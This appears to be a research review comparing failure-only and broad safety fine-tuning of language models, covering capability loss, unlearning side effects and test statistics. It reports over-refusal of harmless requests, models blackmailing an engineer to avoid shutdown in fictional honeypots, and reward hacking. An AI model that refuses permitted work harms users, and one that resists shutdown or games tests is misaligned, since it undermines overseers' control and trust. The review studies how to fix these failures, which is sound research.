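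After training, the model refused 84.8% of the test prompts. Training on this narrow dataset also reduced unsafe answers from 26.3% to 0.1% on three general safety benchmarks, which cover many subjects besides politics. But refusal of harmless XSTest questions rose from 2% to 74%, so the model had learned to refuse far more than manipulation. The drop in unsafe answers may come partly from this general tendency to refuse, and López-Ávila and colleagues conclude that it can't be separated from the rise in refusals of harmless questions.

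Harmless counterparts also reduced unnecessary refusals here. The researchers added about 5,000 political prompts, each similar to a harmful prompt but with an acceptable purpose, to a training set with about 32,000 refusals. Refusal of new harmless counterparts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusal of new harmful prompts fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) combines two such rates in a measure called refusal selectivity:

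$$1-\frac{\text{refusal rate on harmless prompts}}{\text{refusal rate on hazardous prompts}}.$$

Selectivity is 1 if the model refuses only hazardous prompts and 0 if it refuses hazardous and harmless prompts equally often. The counterparts raised it from 0.64 to 0.95. Selectivity can be high even when a model refuses very little, so a developer also needs the refusal rate on hazardous prompts.

Removing refusals in one domain can also weaken them in others. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) made refusals less likely with negative preference optimisation, the fading penalty from machine unlearning. This can be useful when, for instance, a medical chatbot needs to discuss subjects that a general assistant should avoid. The researchers collected each model's own refusals in one domain, penalised them, and measured the effect on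 seven domains.

The table shows the effect of removing refusals about physical safety from Mistral-7B. Each score is the percentage of prompts the model refused or, for bias and toxicity, answered without biased or toxic content.

| Domain | Before | After unlearning | Unlearning with retain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety (the target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
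| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |

The unlearning data contained nothing about bias, yet the model became much more willing to guess, for example, which of two people of different religions had planted a bomb. The retain data combined refusals from the other domains with ordinary instructions, using one to three examples for each unlearned refusal. Mushtaq and colleagues conclude that such data can largely restore the affected domains. This holds for cybersecurity on Mistral, but bias regained less than a third of its loss. On Qwen2.5-7B, cybersecurity fell from 93 to 13 and recovered only to 55.

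How far the effects spread depended on the domain. Removing cybersecurity refusals from Mistral lowered the physical safety score from 94 to 64 but barely changed the scores for most other domains. This fits the model's internal representations, in which cybersecurity was closest to physical safety, while physical safety overlapped with every other domain. A developer might be able to measure this overlap before training to decide which domains to protect and test, although the evidence covers only two interventions.

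This experiment shows that a narrow edit can spread to other domains. Because it removed safety behaviour instead of adding it, it does not show that correcting a safety failure makes a model less safe elsewhere. In López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment, which added refusals, the model gave fewer harmful answers in other domains but refused more harmless requests. The two results are consistent because, in both, refusals outside the target also changed in the direction of the training.

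How far refusal spreads may also depend on how the model first learned the tasks. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained small models on two copying tasks and then taught them to refuse one. Although the other task made up 10% of the fine-tuning data, refusal spread to it in models pretrained on a balanced curriculum, but hardly at all in models pretrained on an imbalanced one. A data mixture that prevents this spread in one model may therefore not prevent it in another.

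### Choosing retain data and its proportion

Retain data should cover each way in which a harmless request can resemble a failure. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this for factual knowledge in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They made models forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster and tested what else the models lost. When the retain questions covered only related topics, most methods left the model unable to say which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". They then added questions that used the same words in another context, questions with the same sentence structure, and general knowledge questions. With gradient ascent plus a retain loss, the model now answered 45% of retained questions correctly, up from 24%, compared with 51% before unlearning. However, they also made the forget questions more varied, and negative preference optimisation did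 not improve, so the retain data may not explain the whole gain.

Very close matches can also be harmful in knowledge unlearning. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports that searching a larger pool for the nearest retain examples found closer ones, but using them badly damaged the behaviour they were meant to protect.

Evidence on how many retain examples are needed is mixed. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2025) found that using only as many retain examples as forget examples gave poor results, again for factual knowledge. But the number of distinct examples may matter less than their total weight in training. In *RA²* (2026), cutting the retain set from 500 texts to 25, and repeating them to keep the amount of training the same, barely changed the score on a general knowledge exam (56.6 and 56.0). The texts were ordinary Wikipedia passages,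 so this result is weak evidence of how many look-alikes a safety fix needs.

Lu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a training set with about 5% refusals was often enough to make a model answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely. When developers add safety data to ordinary task training, a larger share can make the model less safe. *GR-SAP* (2026) found that 10% was enough to preserve safety, and that on one test Llama 3's harmful score rose from 0.9% to 8.1% as the share approached 30%. *DataRx* (2026) found that more safety data generally reduced attack success and increased over-refusal, but that the effect varied between safety datasets. These experiments were designed to preserve existing safety rather than correct selected failures, so their percentages are only a starting point for training on failures.

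No study has tested a complete procedure for failure-only safety training, but the evidence supports the following one:

1. Measure the original model's refusals on harmless look-alikes, plain harmless requests and harmful requests from several domains. Decide how much each rate may change.
2. Write a harmless counterpart for each failed prompt, changing the purpose but keeping the form and as many details as possible. Check that the new request is really harmless, and set aside some pairs for testing.
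3. Add prompts that share only the alarming words or only the disguise, along with ordinary requests. If the failures are all role play, for example, include harmless role play on many subjects.
4. Let the original model answer the harmless prompts, and keep only helpful answers. López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from an outside dataset with checked answers from the model itself, and refusal of XSTest questions fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. Where the model already refuses a harmless request, repair that refusal, as FATE does for agents.
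5. Include some harmful requests from other domains that the model already refuses. Helpful answers alone can weaken safety: Gupta and colleagues' Control run raised the success rate on one set of plainly harmful requests from 1.1% to 6.8%.
6. Start with one harmless example for each failure, then try ratios such as one to four and four to one. Keep the failures and the number of times the model sees them the same in every run.
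7. Discard any run that misses the safety target on new attacks. Among the rest, choose the one that refuses the fewest held-out look-alikes, provided that the other rates stay within their limits. If no run qualifies, change the retain prompts or the wording of the safe answers before adding more data.

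## Capability loss compared with broad safety training

The main argument for failure-only training is that broad safety training makes a model less capable. Researchers have measured losses from broad training ranging from about one point to more than 30 points on reasoning tests. Much of the difference comes from how the safe answers are written, and developers can change how they are written without leaving out any prompts.

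### How large the loss can be

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured capability loss in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 harmful prompts with safe answers for five passes through the data. One dataset, DirectRefusal, gave every prompt the same short reasoning followed by a refusal. The other was a sample from SafeChain, in which another reasoning model wrote long reasoning for each prompt.

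The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH-500 (mathematics), followed by the share of harmful test prompts that got a harmful answer.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

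DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but halved the reasoning score, leaving it below the 40.8 that the model's predecessor scored before any reasoning training. The fixed, short reasoning probably trained the model to reason briefly about everything, including mathematics.

Broad safety training can reduce a model's capability without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell from 49.5 to 41.4 while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, lost only one point on GPQA after training on the same data. Huang and colleagues suggest that it lost so little because SafeChain's reasoning came from a closely related model.

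Training only on failures would probably have made little difference to s1.1-32B. The model gave harmful answers to 60% of the test prompts, so if the training prompts were similar, a failure-only set would have kept more than half of them, paired with the same stock refusals.

### Better data, and how much the setup matters

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, reduced capability loss with a small, filtered dataset. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 41,000. DeepSeek-R1 answered each one, reasoning from a written safety policy. GPT-4o scored the answers for safety, use of the relevant policy and soundness of reasoning, and 2,368 received full marks on all three. The researchers kept 1,000 of these, balanced across topics and sources.

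In one study, safety training raised the average safety score of five models by 40 points and lowered their average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge by 1.1 points. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Individual models' changes on those five tests ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.3.

The dataset's small size does not explain the small loss in capability. Wang and colleagues also trained two of the models on SafeChain, using either 1,000 examples or all 40,000. The 1.5B model scored 41.3 with the small set and 40.0 with the full one, and the 7B model scored 60.6 and 59.7. Forty times as much data therefore lowered the scores by only about one point. This is some evidence against the idea that failure-only training protects capability by leaving most prompts out.

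Other teams measured larger losses from STAR-1. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training s1.1-7B on it lowered the average reasoning score from 57.8 to 40.7. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high as Wang and colleagues' and a model from a different family. They also limited reasoning and answer together to 5,000 tokens, so a model that wrote more after training could lose points by reaching the limit. Even on the models from Wang and colleagues' study, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of 2.5 to 4.7 points. A single figure for the capability loss from a safety dataset is therefore not very informative without the model, learning rate and test conditions.

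### Rewriting the answers in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues suspected that capability loss occurs because the training answers differ from what the model would write itself. Before training s1.1-7B, they had it restate each safe answer and the reasoning behind it in its own words. If the restatement exceeded the token limit or commented on the task instead of performing it, they used the original text.

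The next table compares training on the original and rewritten versions of three datasets. One of them, R1-ACT, gives each answer a fixed three-step structure. Before training, the model scored 57.8 for reasoning and 38.3 for safety.

| Dataset | Reasoning: original | Reasoning: rewritten | Safety: original | Safety: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
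| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Ordinary training on DirectRefusal lowered capability by 39 points, and rewriting the answers recovered 30 of them. Both runs used the same prompts, so the improvement came entirely from the answers. But training on the rewritten versions still lowered capability by 9 to 16 points, and s1.1-32B lost 8 points with the rewritten DirectRefusal.

The amount of data mattered more here than in Wang and colleagues' SafeChain experiment. As Xie and colleagues increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples beyond 100, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Adding more stock refusals apparently does further damage to a model's reasoning, while adding more examples of varied reasoning does not.

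A few examples may also be enough to make a model safer. Training on ten DirectRefusal examples raised the safety score from 38.3 to 89.3. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. But the ten examples also raised the model's refusal rate on the harmless but alarming questions in XSTest from 0% to 48%, almost as high as after training on all 1,000 examples.

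These results give some support to training on less data, but not specifically to training on failures. If a developer has only stock refusals to use as targets, a small failure set should damage capabilities less than a large broad one, but a small random sample of the broad set might do as little damage.

### Correcting the model as it writes

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents OPSA, a method that trains a model on its own answers instead of fixed ones. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, reads each prompt and the model's answer, along with an added instruction to refuse if the prompt is harmful and to be helpful if it is harmless. At every token, training reduces the KL divergence between the two models' predictions.

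The instruction has to be strong enough to change the teacher's behaviour. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. Those that did so more often produced safer models after training.

OPSA was compared with two methods that use the same source of prompts. SafeChain trains the model on another model's answers. ThinkSafe trains it on its own answers, which it writes once, before training, with an instruction to refuse harmful requests. The figures below are averages over five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The reasoning score combines tests of mathematics, science and coding, and the safety score counts both harmful answers and needless refusals as failures.

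| Training | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 67.2 |
| SafeChain | 63.8 | 74.5 |
| ThinkSafe | 64.8 | 85.7 |
| OPSA | 67.9 | 89.7 |

Models trained with OPSA lost less than half a point of reasoning performance on average, although the smallest model lost 3.7 points. OPSA's average advantage over ThinkSafe was 3.0 points, but this depends heavily on one coding test, HumanEval, where the gap was 8.7 points. On the other four tests, the average gap was 1.6 points.

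The methods being compared also differ in more than one way. OPSA trains on answers the model generates during training, but it also replaces imitation with a comparison at every token and uses an instruction that the researchers selected for its effect. Any of these differences could have helped.

OPSA trains on a broad set of prompts but achieves much of what failure-only training is meant to achieve. Where the model's predictions already match the teacher's, the divergence is small, so the update is too. The correction falls mostly on the first few tokens of answers to harmful prompts, which determine whether the model complies or refuses. The developer doesn't need to decide in advance which prompts count as failures.

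### Removing the part of the update that hurts reasoning

SAVeR² also starts from broad safety data, but it drops prompts the model already handles and favours those of moderate difficulty. After a warm-up on 100 STAR-1 examples, it uses reinforcement learning on a mix of safety prompts and reasoning problems. Four safety rewards cover the reasoning, the absence of harmful content, whether the answer is consistent with the reasoning, and how useful the answer is.

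At each step, the method checks whether the safety update would make reasoning worse. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses. If their inner product is negative, a step that reduces the safety loss increases the reasoning loss, so Sun and colleagues replace $g_s$ with

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

For example, suppose the model has two weights, with $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_s=(-1,2)$. The inner product is −1, and the formula gives $\tilde g_s=(0,2)$. The update keeps the part of $g_s$ that improves safety without affecting reasoning and discards the part that would harm reasoning. The guarantee is approximate because it holds only for very small steps and for the reasoning problems in the batch.

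The table shows average scores on five general tests and on a set of safety tests for three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model size | General: before | General: STAR-1 | General: SAVeR² | Safety: before | Safety: STAR-1 | Safety: SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9 | 43.5 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 78.2 | 82.7 |
| 7B | 65.5 | 61.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 82.8 | 92.8 |
| 14B | 73.4 | 68.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 87.2 | 94.3 |

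Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The average scores nearly support this, but scores on some tests fell. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the 7B model fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on MMLU.

It is also hard to tell how much the projection contributed. Without it, the 7B model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on MATH-500 and 32.5 instead of 33.7 on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench scores are consistent with a test of 166 problems, so the gap there would be two problems. Removing the reasoning data had a similar effect on mathematics and a larger one on coding.

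SAVeR² selects prompts by difficulty, which is the part of its method closest to failure-only training. When the researchers replaced this selection with random sampling, the reward never stabilized during training. That is a good reason to leave out easy prompts in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show whether leaving them out preserves the model's other abilities.

### What predicts forgetting

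Several of these remedies bring the training answers closer to what the model would write anyway. Shenfeld and colleagues studied why this should matter, using tasks unrelated to safety. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either reinforcement learning or imitation. They tried dozens of settings for each method, then compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while imitation lowered them, most sharply in mathematics.

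To find out what causes the loss, the researchers built a small version of the problem. They took a network that could recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing and trained it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so there were many equally good solutions. They then measured how much the network forgot about clothing.

The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, it explained 71%. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58% in the digit experiment.

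Imitation did not always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. It caused less when Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network on the correct labels closest to its original predictions. With either method, forgetting depended on how far the trained network was from the original.

Reinforcement learning could stay close because it uses on-policy data or because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two explanations by training on science questions with four methods:

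| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current answers | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Answers collected in advance from elsewhere | Imitation: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO, and 1–0 Reinforce trains the model to imitate its own current correct answers. Learning from wrong answers made little difference in either row. If a failure-only method preserves capability, it is therefore probably because it uses on-policy data rather than because it penalises failures.

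### How far a safety fix has to move the model

A result that Shenfeld and colleagues prove for right and wrong answers also applies to safe and harmful ones. Among all policies that never give a harmful answer to a prompt, the closest to the original keeps the safe answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. If the original model's failure rate on the prompt is $h$, every safe answer becomes $1/(1-h)$ times as likely, and the divergence from the original is

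$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y\ \text{safe}}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{1-h}\log\frac{1}{1-h}=-\log(1-h).$$

This is 0.11 for a prompt that fails 10% of the time and 2.3 for one that fails 90% of the time. For a prompt that never fails, it is zero. (The best predictor of forgetting in the digit experiment used the opposite direction of divergence, but this direction did almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation.)

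Suppose the developer instead trains the model to always give one stock refusal, worded in a way the original model would have used once in 1,000 answers. The divergence is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, even on a prompt that the original model already answered safely.

In the example of 100 prompts with two failures, leaving out the other 98 should therefore prevent considerable damage if their targets are stock refusals, but almost none if the targets are fresh samples of the model's own safe answers. The calculation also suggests that the hardest failures pose the greatest risk to capability, because they require the largest changes. It doesn't account for how an update on one prompt affects others, so it can't be used to determine the size of the loss.

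### Why the answers have to stay fresh

A developer who samples the model's safe answers once and trains on them repeatedly does not get the full benefit, because the model learns to favour those answers over others that were equally good. *Retaining by Doing* tested this by training small Llama and Qwen models on one task and measuring the average drop in accuracy on others, including two safety tests. The table shows the drop for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after training on IFEval (following instructions), MMLU or Countdown (arithmetic puzzles).

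| Training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a larger model's correct answers | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Imitating its own correct answers, sampled once | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

Training on the model's own answers helped a great deal on IFEval but not on the other two tasks. In experiments on two Qwen models, imitation caused little or no forgetting when the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Generating answers once per pass takes much less compute than sampling before every update.

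They also ruled out the KL penalty and the comparison of answers with one another as explanations for the low forgetting. Models trained by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty forgot no more than those trained with one, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that does not compare answers also forgot little, though they learned less.

KL divergence may not fully explain the forgetting. Training Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a larger model's MMLU answers produced a larger KL divergence from the original model than training it on its own answers (9.2 against 3.0), but caused slightly less forgetting (11.9 points against 14.0). In a simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did. This may apply to some safety failures, especially on prompts that the model almost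 never answers safely.

### What this means for failure-only methods

Failure-only methods differ a lot in how fresh their data are. Gupta and colleagues sampled their training answers once, as in the middle row of the table, and Yao and colleagues took theirs from a public dataset. FATE and RePO keep generating new answers during training, so they probably carry less risk of capability loss.

Some methods also limit how much of the model can change. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that updates only the 1% of weights most important for safety. The resulting model's attack success rate was within 1.2 points of full fine-tuning's, and its scores in mathematics, knowledge and coding stayed close to the original model's. Xie and colleagues trained a small added component instead of the full model. Training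 it on rewritten answers raised safety from 38.3 to 98.7 and reasoning from 57.8 to 59.2, while training it on the original answers did not improve safety.

If a developer combines failure mining with the model's own answers and a small added component, as Gupta and colleagues did, any capability that survives could be due to the last two methods, neither of which selects failures.

Choosing failures could still help indirectly, by making the model safer with fewer updates. *DataRx* provides some evidence for this. It split harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered, paired them all with the same stock refusal, and mixed one group or the other into ordinary task training. In all three models tested, training on the prompts the model had answered reduced attack success more.

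The paper then ranks safety examples by how much more strongly the model's internal representation indicates refusal for the reference answer than for the model's own answer. When examples chosen this way made up an extra 1% of the training data, the average attack success rate for Llama3-8B-Instruct was 13.7%, compared with 59.2% for random examples. If a developer can reach the same level of safety with far fewer examples, training may change the model less. But these experiments compared datasets of the same size, so they do not show whether a failure-only run that stopped earlier would preserve more capability.

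### The experiment that would settle it

No published study seems to compare how failure-only and broad safety training affect general capability at equal safety and compute. Gupta and colleagues did not run broad safety training, and RePO's comparison with Safe RLHF measured helpfulness instead of capability.

A suitable experiment could start with 10,000 risky prompts, of which the model sometimes fails on 1,000. The developer would train six versions of the model:

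| Prompts | Model's own safe answers | Stock refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 failures | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| 1,000 prompts chosen at random | Version 3 | Version 4 |
| All 10,000 prompts | Version 5 | Version 6 |

The random set is needed because a failure set is both smaller and harder than the full set. If versions 1 and 3 both preserve more capability than version 5, the advantage comes from using less data. If version 1 also does better than version 3, selecting failures matters too. If versions 1, 3 and 5 perform alike and all do better than the versions with stock refusals, the source of the answers matters most. This last result seems most likely from the evidence so far.

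The details could easily decide the outcome:

1. Use the same retain data in every version, or none. Sample the model's own answers again before each pass through the data.
2. Give every version the same number of training steps, which means that the smaller sets will repeat. Report the cost of finding the failures separately.
3. Try several learning rates and save the model at regular intervals. Plot capability against attack success on new attacks, and compare versions where their attack success rates are equal.
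4. Compare refusals of harmless requests at the same points.
5. Repeat each run with several random seeds.

The third step prevents the common mistake of comparing final models without matching their capability. A version that has barely changed will keep its capability but will also be less safe, so such a comparison can favor a method that did too little. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that researchers studying ordinary fine-tuning should fix a capability goal before comparing safety, since arbitrary training settings otherwise determine the result. It also finds that fine-tuned models sometimes give incoherent answers to safety prompts, that automatic judges are unreliable on such answers, and that conclusions can change with the choice of benchmark or judge.

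### How small a loss a test can detect

Even a well-designed experiment can miss a real loss if the capability test is too small. Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly before safety training. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{1000}}\approx 0.028,$$

or 2.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from 67.2% to 72.8%. After training, the model answers 65% correctly, with an interval from 62.0% to 68.0%. The two intervals overlap. A developer who reports a loss only when the intervals are separate would conclude that the model had passed, despite a drop of five points. At this level of accuracy, the rule would miss any drop smaller than about 5.8 points.

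Comparing intervals this way is too lenient because the two scores are unlikely to both be wrong by the full margin in opposite directions. A direct test of the difference between two independent scores has a margin of about 4.1 points, which is small enough to detect the drop.

A paired comparison is better still. Both models answer the same questions, so the developer can ignore those on which the result did not change and count only the rest. Suppose 80 questions go from right to wrong and 30 go from wrong to right, for a net loss of 50. With $b=80$, $c=30$ and $n=1000$, the margin for the difference is

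$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}\approx 0.020.$$

With pairing, the estimated loss is 5.0 points, give or take 2.0. Pairing helps because most of the uncertainty in each separate score comes from which questions happen to be on the test, and both models answer the same questions. It helps less when training changes many answers in both directions. If 150 questions had gone from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right, the margin would have been 3.1 points.

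Detecting a small capability loss requires a large test. If training changes the result on 11% of questions, as in the first example, a developer needs about 8,600 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of one percentage point. MMLU-Pro is large enough, with about 12,000 questions, but GPQA (198), HumanEval (164) and AIME 2024 (30) are too small.

Some of the differences above reflect a small number of test questions. The ten-point drop in s1.1-32B's AIME score after SafeChain training amounts to three questions. In Wang and colleagues' study, one AIME question changes a model's five-test average by 0.67 points. Their 32B model's apparent gain of 1.3 points depended on getting 12 more HumanEval problems right, which alone added 1.5 points to the average. The 31-point loss from DirectRefusal is far too large to be noise, but differences of a point or two between the better methods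 could easily be noise.

Finding no significant capability loss does not show that there is none. A developer should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, say two points, and pass the model only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below that limit. A model with an estimated loss of 0.5 points and a margin of error of two points would fail, because the true loss could be as high as 2.5 points.

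Testing both models on the same questions removes the variation due to question choice, but chance differences between training runs remain. Two runs with different seeds can produce models whose scores differ by a point or more, and testing one of those models on more questions won't reveal this. If a developer trains many versions and reports the one with the best capability score, that score may partly reflect luck, so the developer should test that version again on questions not used to choose it.

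## Whether the fix reaches unseen failures and survives later training

A fine-tuned model can still fail when the same problem takes a new form, even if it stays capable, keeps answering harmless questions and behaves well on every training prompt. It can also lose the fix when someone fine-tunes it for another task. Failure-only training seems especially vulnerable to the first risk, because developers can train only on the failures they have found.

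### Training on scenarios like the failed test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies, including its own, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this. The main measure was three honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt an AI agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

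The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which a judge found that the assistant had resisted the temptation. This lowered the misalignment rate, the share of runs in which the model gave in, only to 15%.

Next, they changed the responses by adding instructions during sampling, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant still resisted the unethical option, but it usually explained the ethics of its choice instead of just ignoring that option. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

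| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The test-like data were narrow but not strictly failure-only. The researchers did not select scenarios that the model had failed, and Sonnet 4 already resisted in 78% of test runs, so most of the ordinary responses probably showed what the model would have done anyway. If the researchers sampled each scenario once, the filter removed every scenario in which the model gave in, and those may have been the most useful. A failure-only dataset would have kept those scenarios and paired them with good responses, and training on it might have done better than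 15%.

### Advice to users

The last row of the table comes from a dataset that looks very different from the honeypots. In it, a user rather than the AI faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and asks the model for advice. The model uses no tools and has no stake in the outcome. Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misalignment as much as training on 85 million tokens of data resembling the test.

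The unfamiliar prompts alone do not explain the improvement. To build the dataset, Claude wrote scenarios based on sections of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. It then improved the prompts, drafted responses and rewrote them to follow the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped rewriting the responses, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. Skipping the prompt improvements instead raised the rate only to 2%.

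The model trained on advice data also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Test-like training had not reduced misalignment on this kind of audit. That makes test-like training risky, because it removes the test failures that warn of misalignment without removing much of the misalignment itself.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, may be an example of a fix that did not carry over to unseen failures. Anthropic trained it on the test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training data, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

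Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In unfamiliar situations as an agent, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned about AI characters before safety training, including from science fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

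Several broad changes also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary harmful chat requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the honeypots improved faster during reinforcement learning.

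Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak. They object to using it against blackmail because they regard blackmail as a symptom of a wider failure. A developer therefore needs some idea of why the model fails before deciding how narrow the training should be.

### Rewarding good behaviour in general

OpenAI researchers obtained a similar result in 2026 with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They trained one model with these conversations as 5% of its reinforcement learning data and standard data as the rest. They trained a comparison model on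 standard data alone, with the same amount of compute.

The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. The model also scored at least as well as the comparison model on science, mathematics, software engineering and instruction following.

To test how far the training carried over, the researchers limited the 5% to conversations about health. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, for example, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

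The reward mattered more than the prompts. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly. Similarly, Anthropic's advice prompts had little effect until Claude rewrote the responses.

The training made the model somewhat more cautious. It refused 2.7% of everyday requests, while the comparison model refused 1.5%. But refusals do not explain most of the improvement. Among prompts that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

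Neither company compared its broad method with training on selected failures. The experiments show that a small amount of broad data can improve behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but they do not show that training only on failures would do worse if the responses were equally good.

### Repairing one failure at a time

The best evidence for targeted fixes comes from an August 2026 study in which AI agents did the research, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, to repair ten failures in small open models, with each team working on one failure. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

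The score covered three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that training had closed,

$$c=\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}},$$

and took the geometric mean across benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on the third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it closes none of the gap on one of them, its total score is zero. The agents therefore had to improve every benchmark.

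| Failure | Model | Gap closed | Size of larger test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | 2× |
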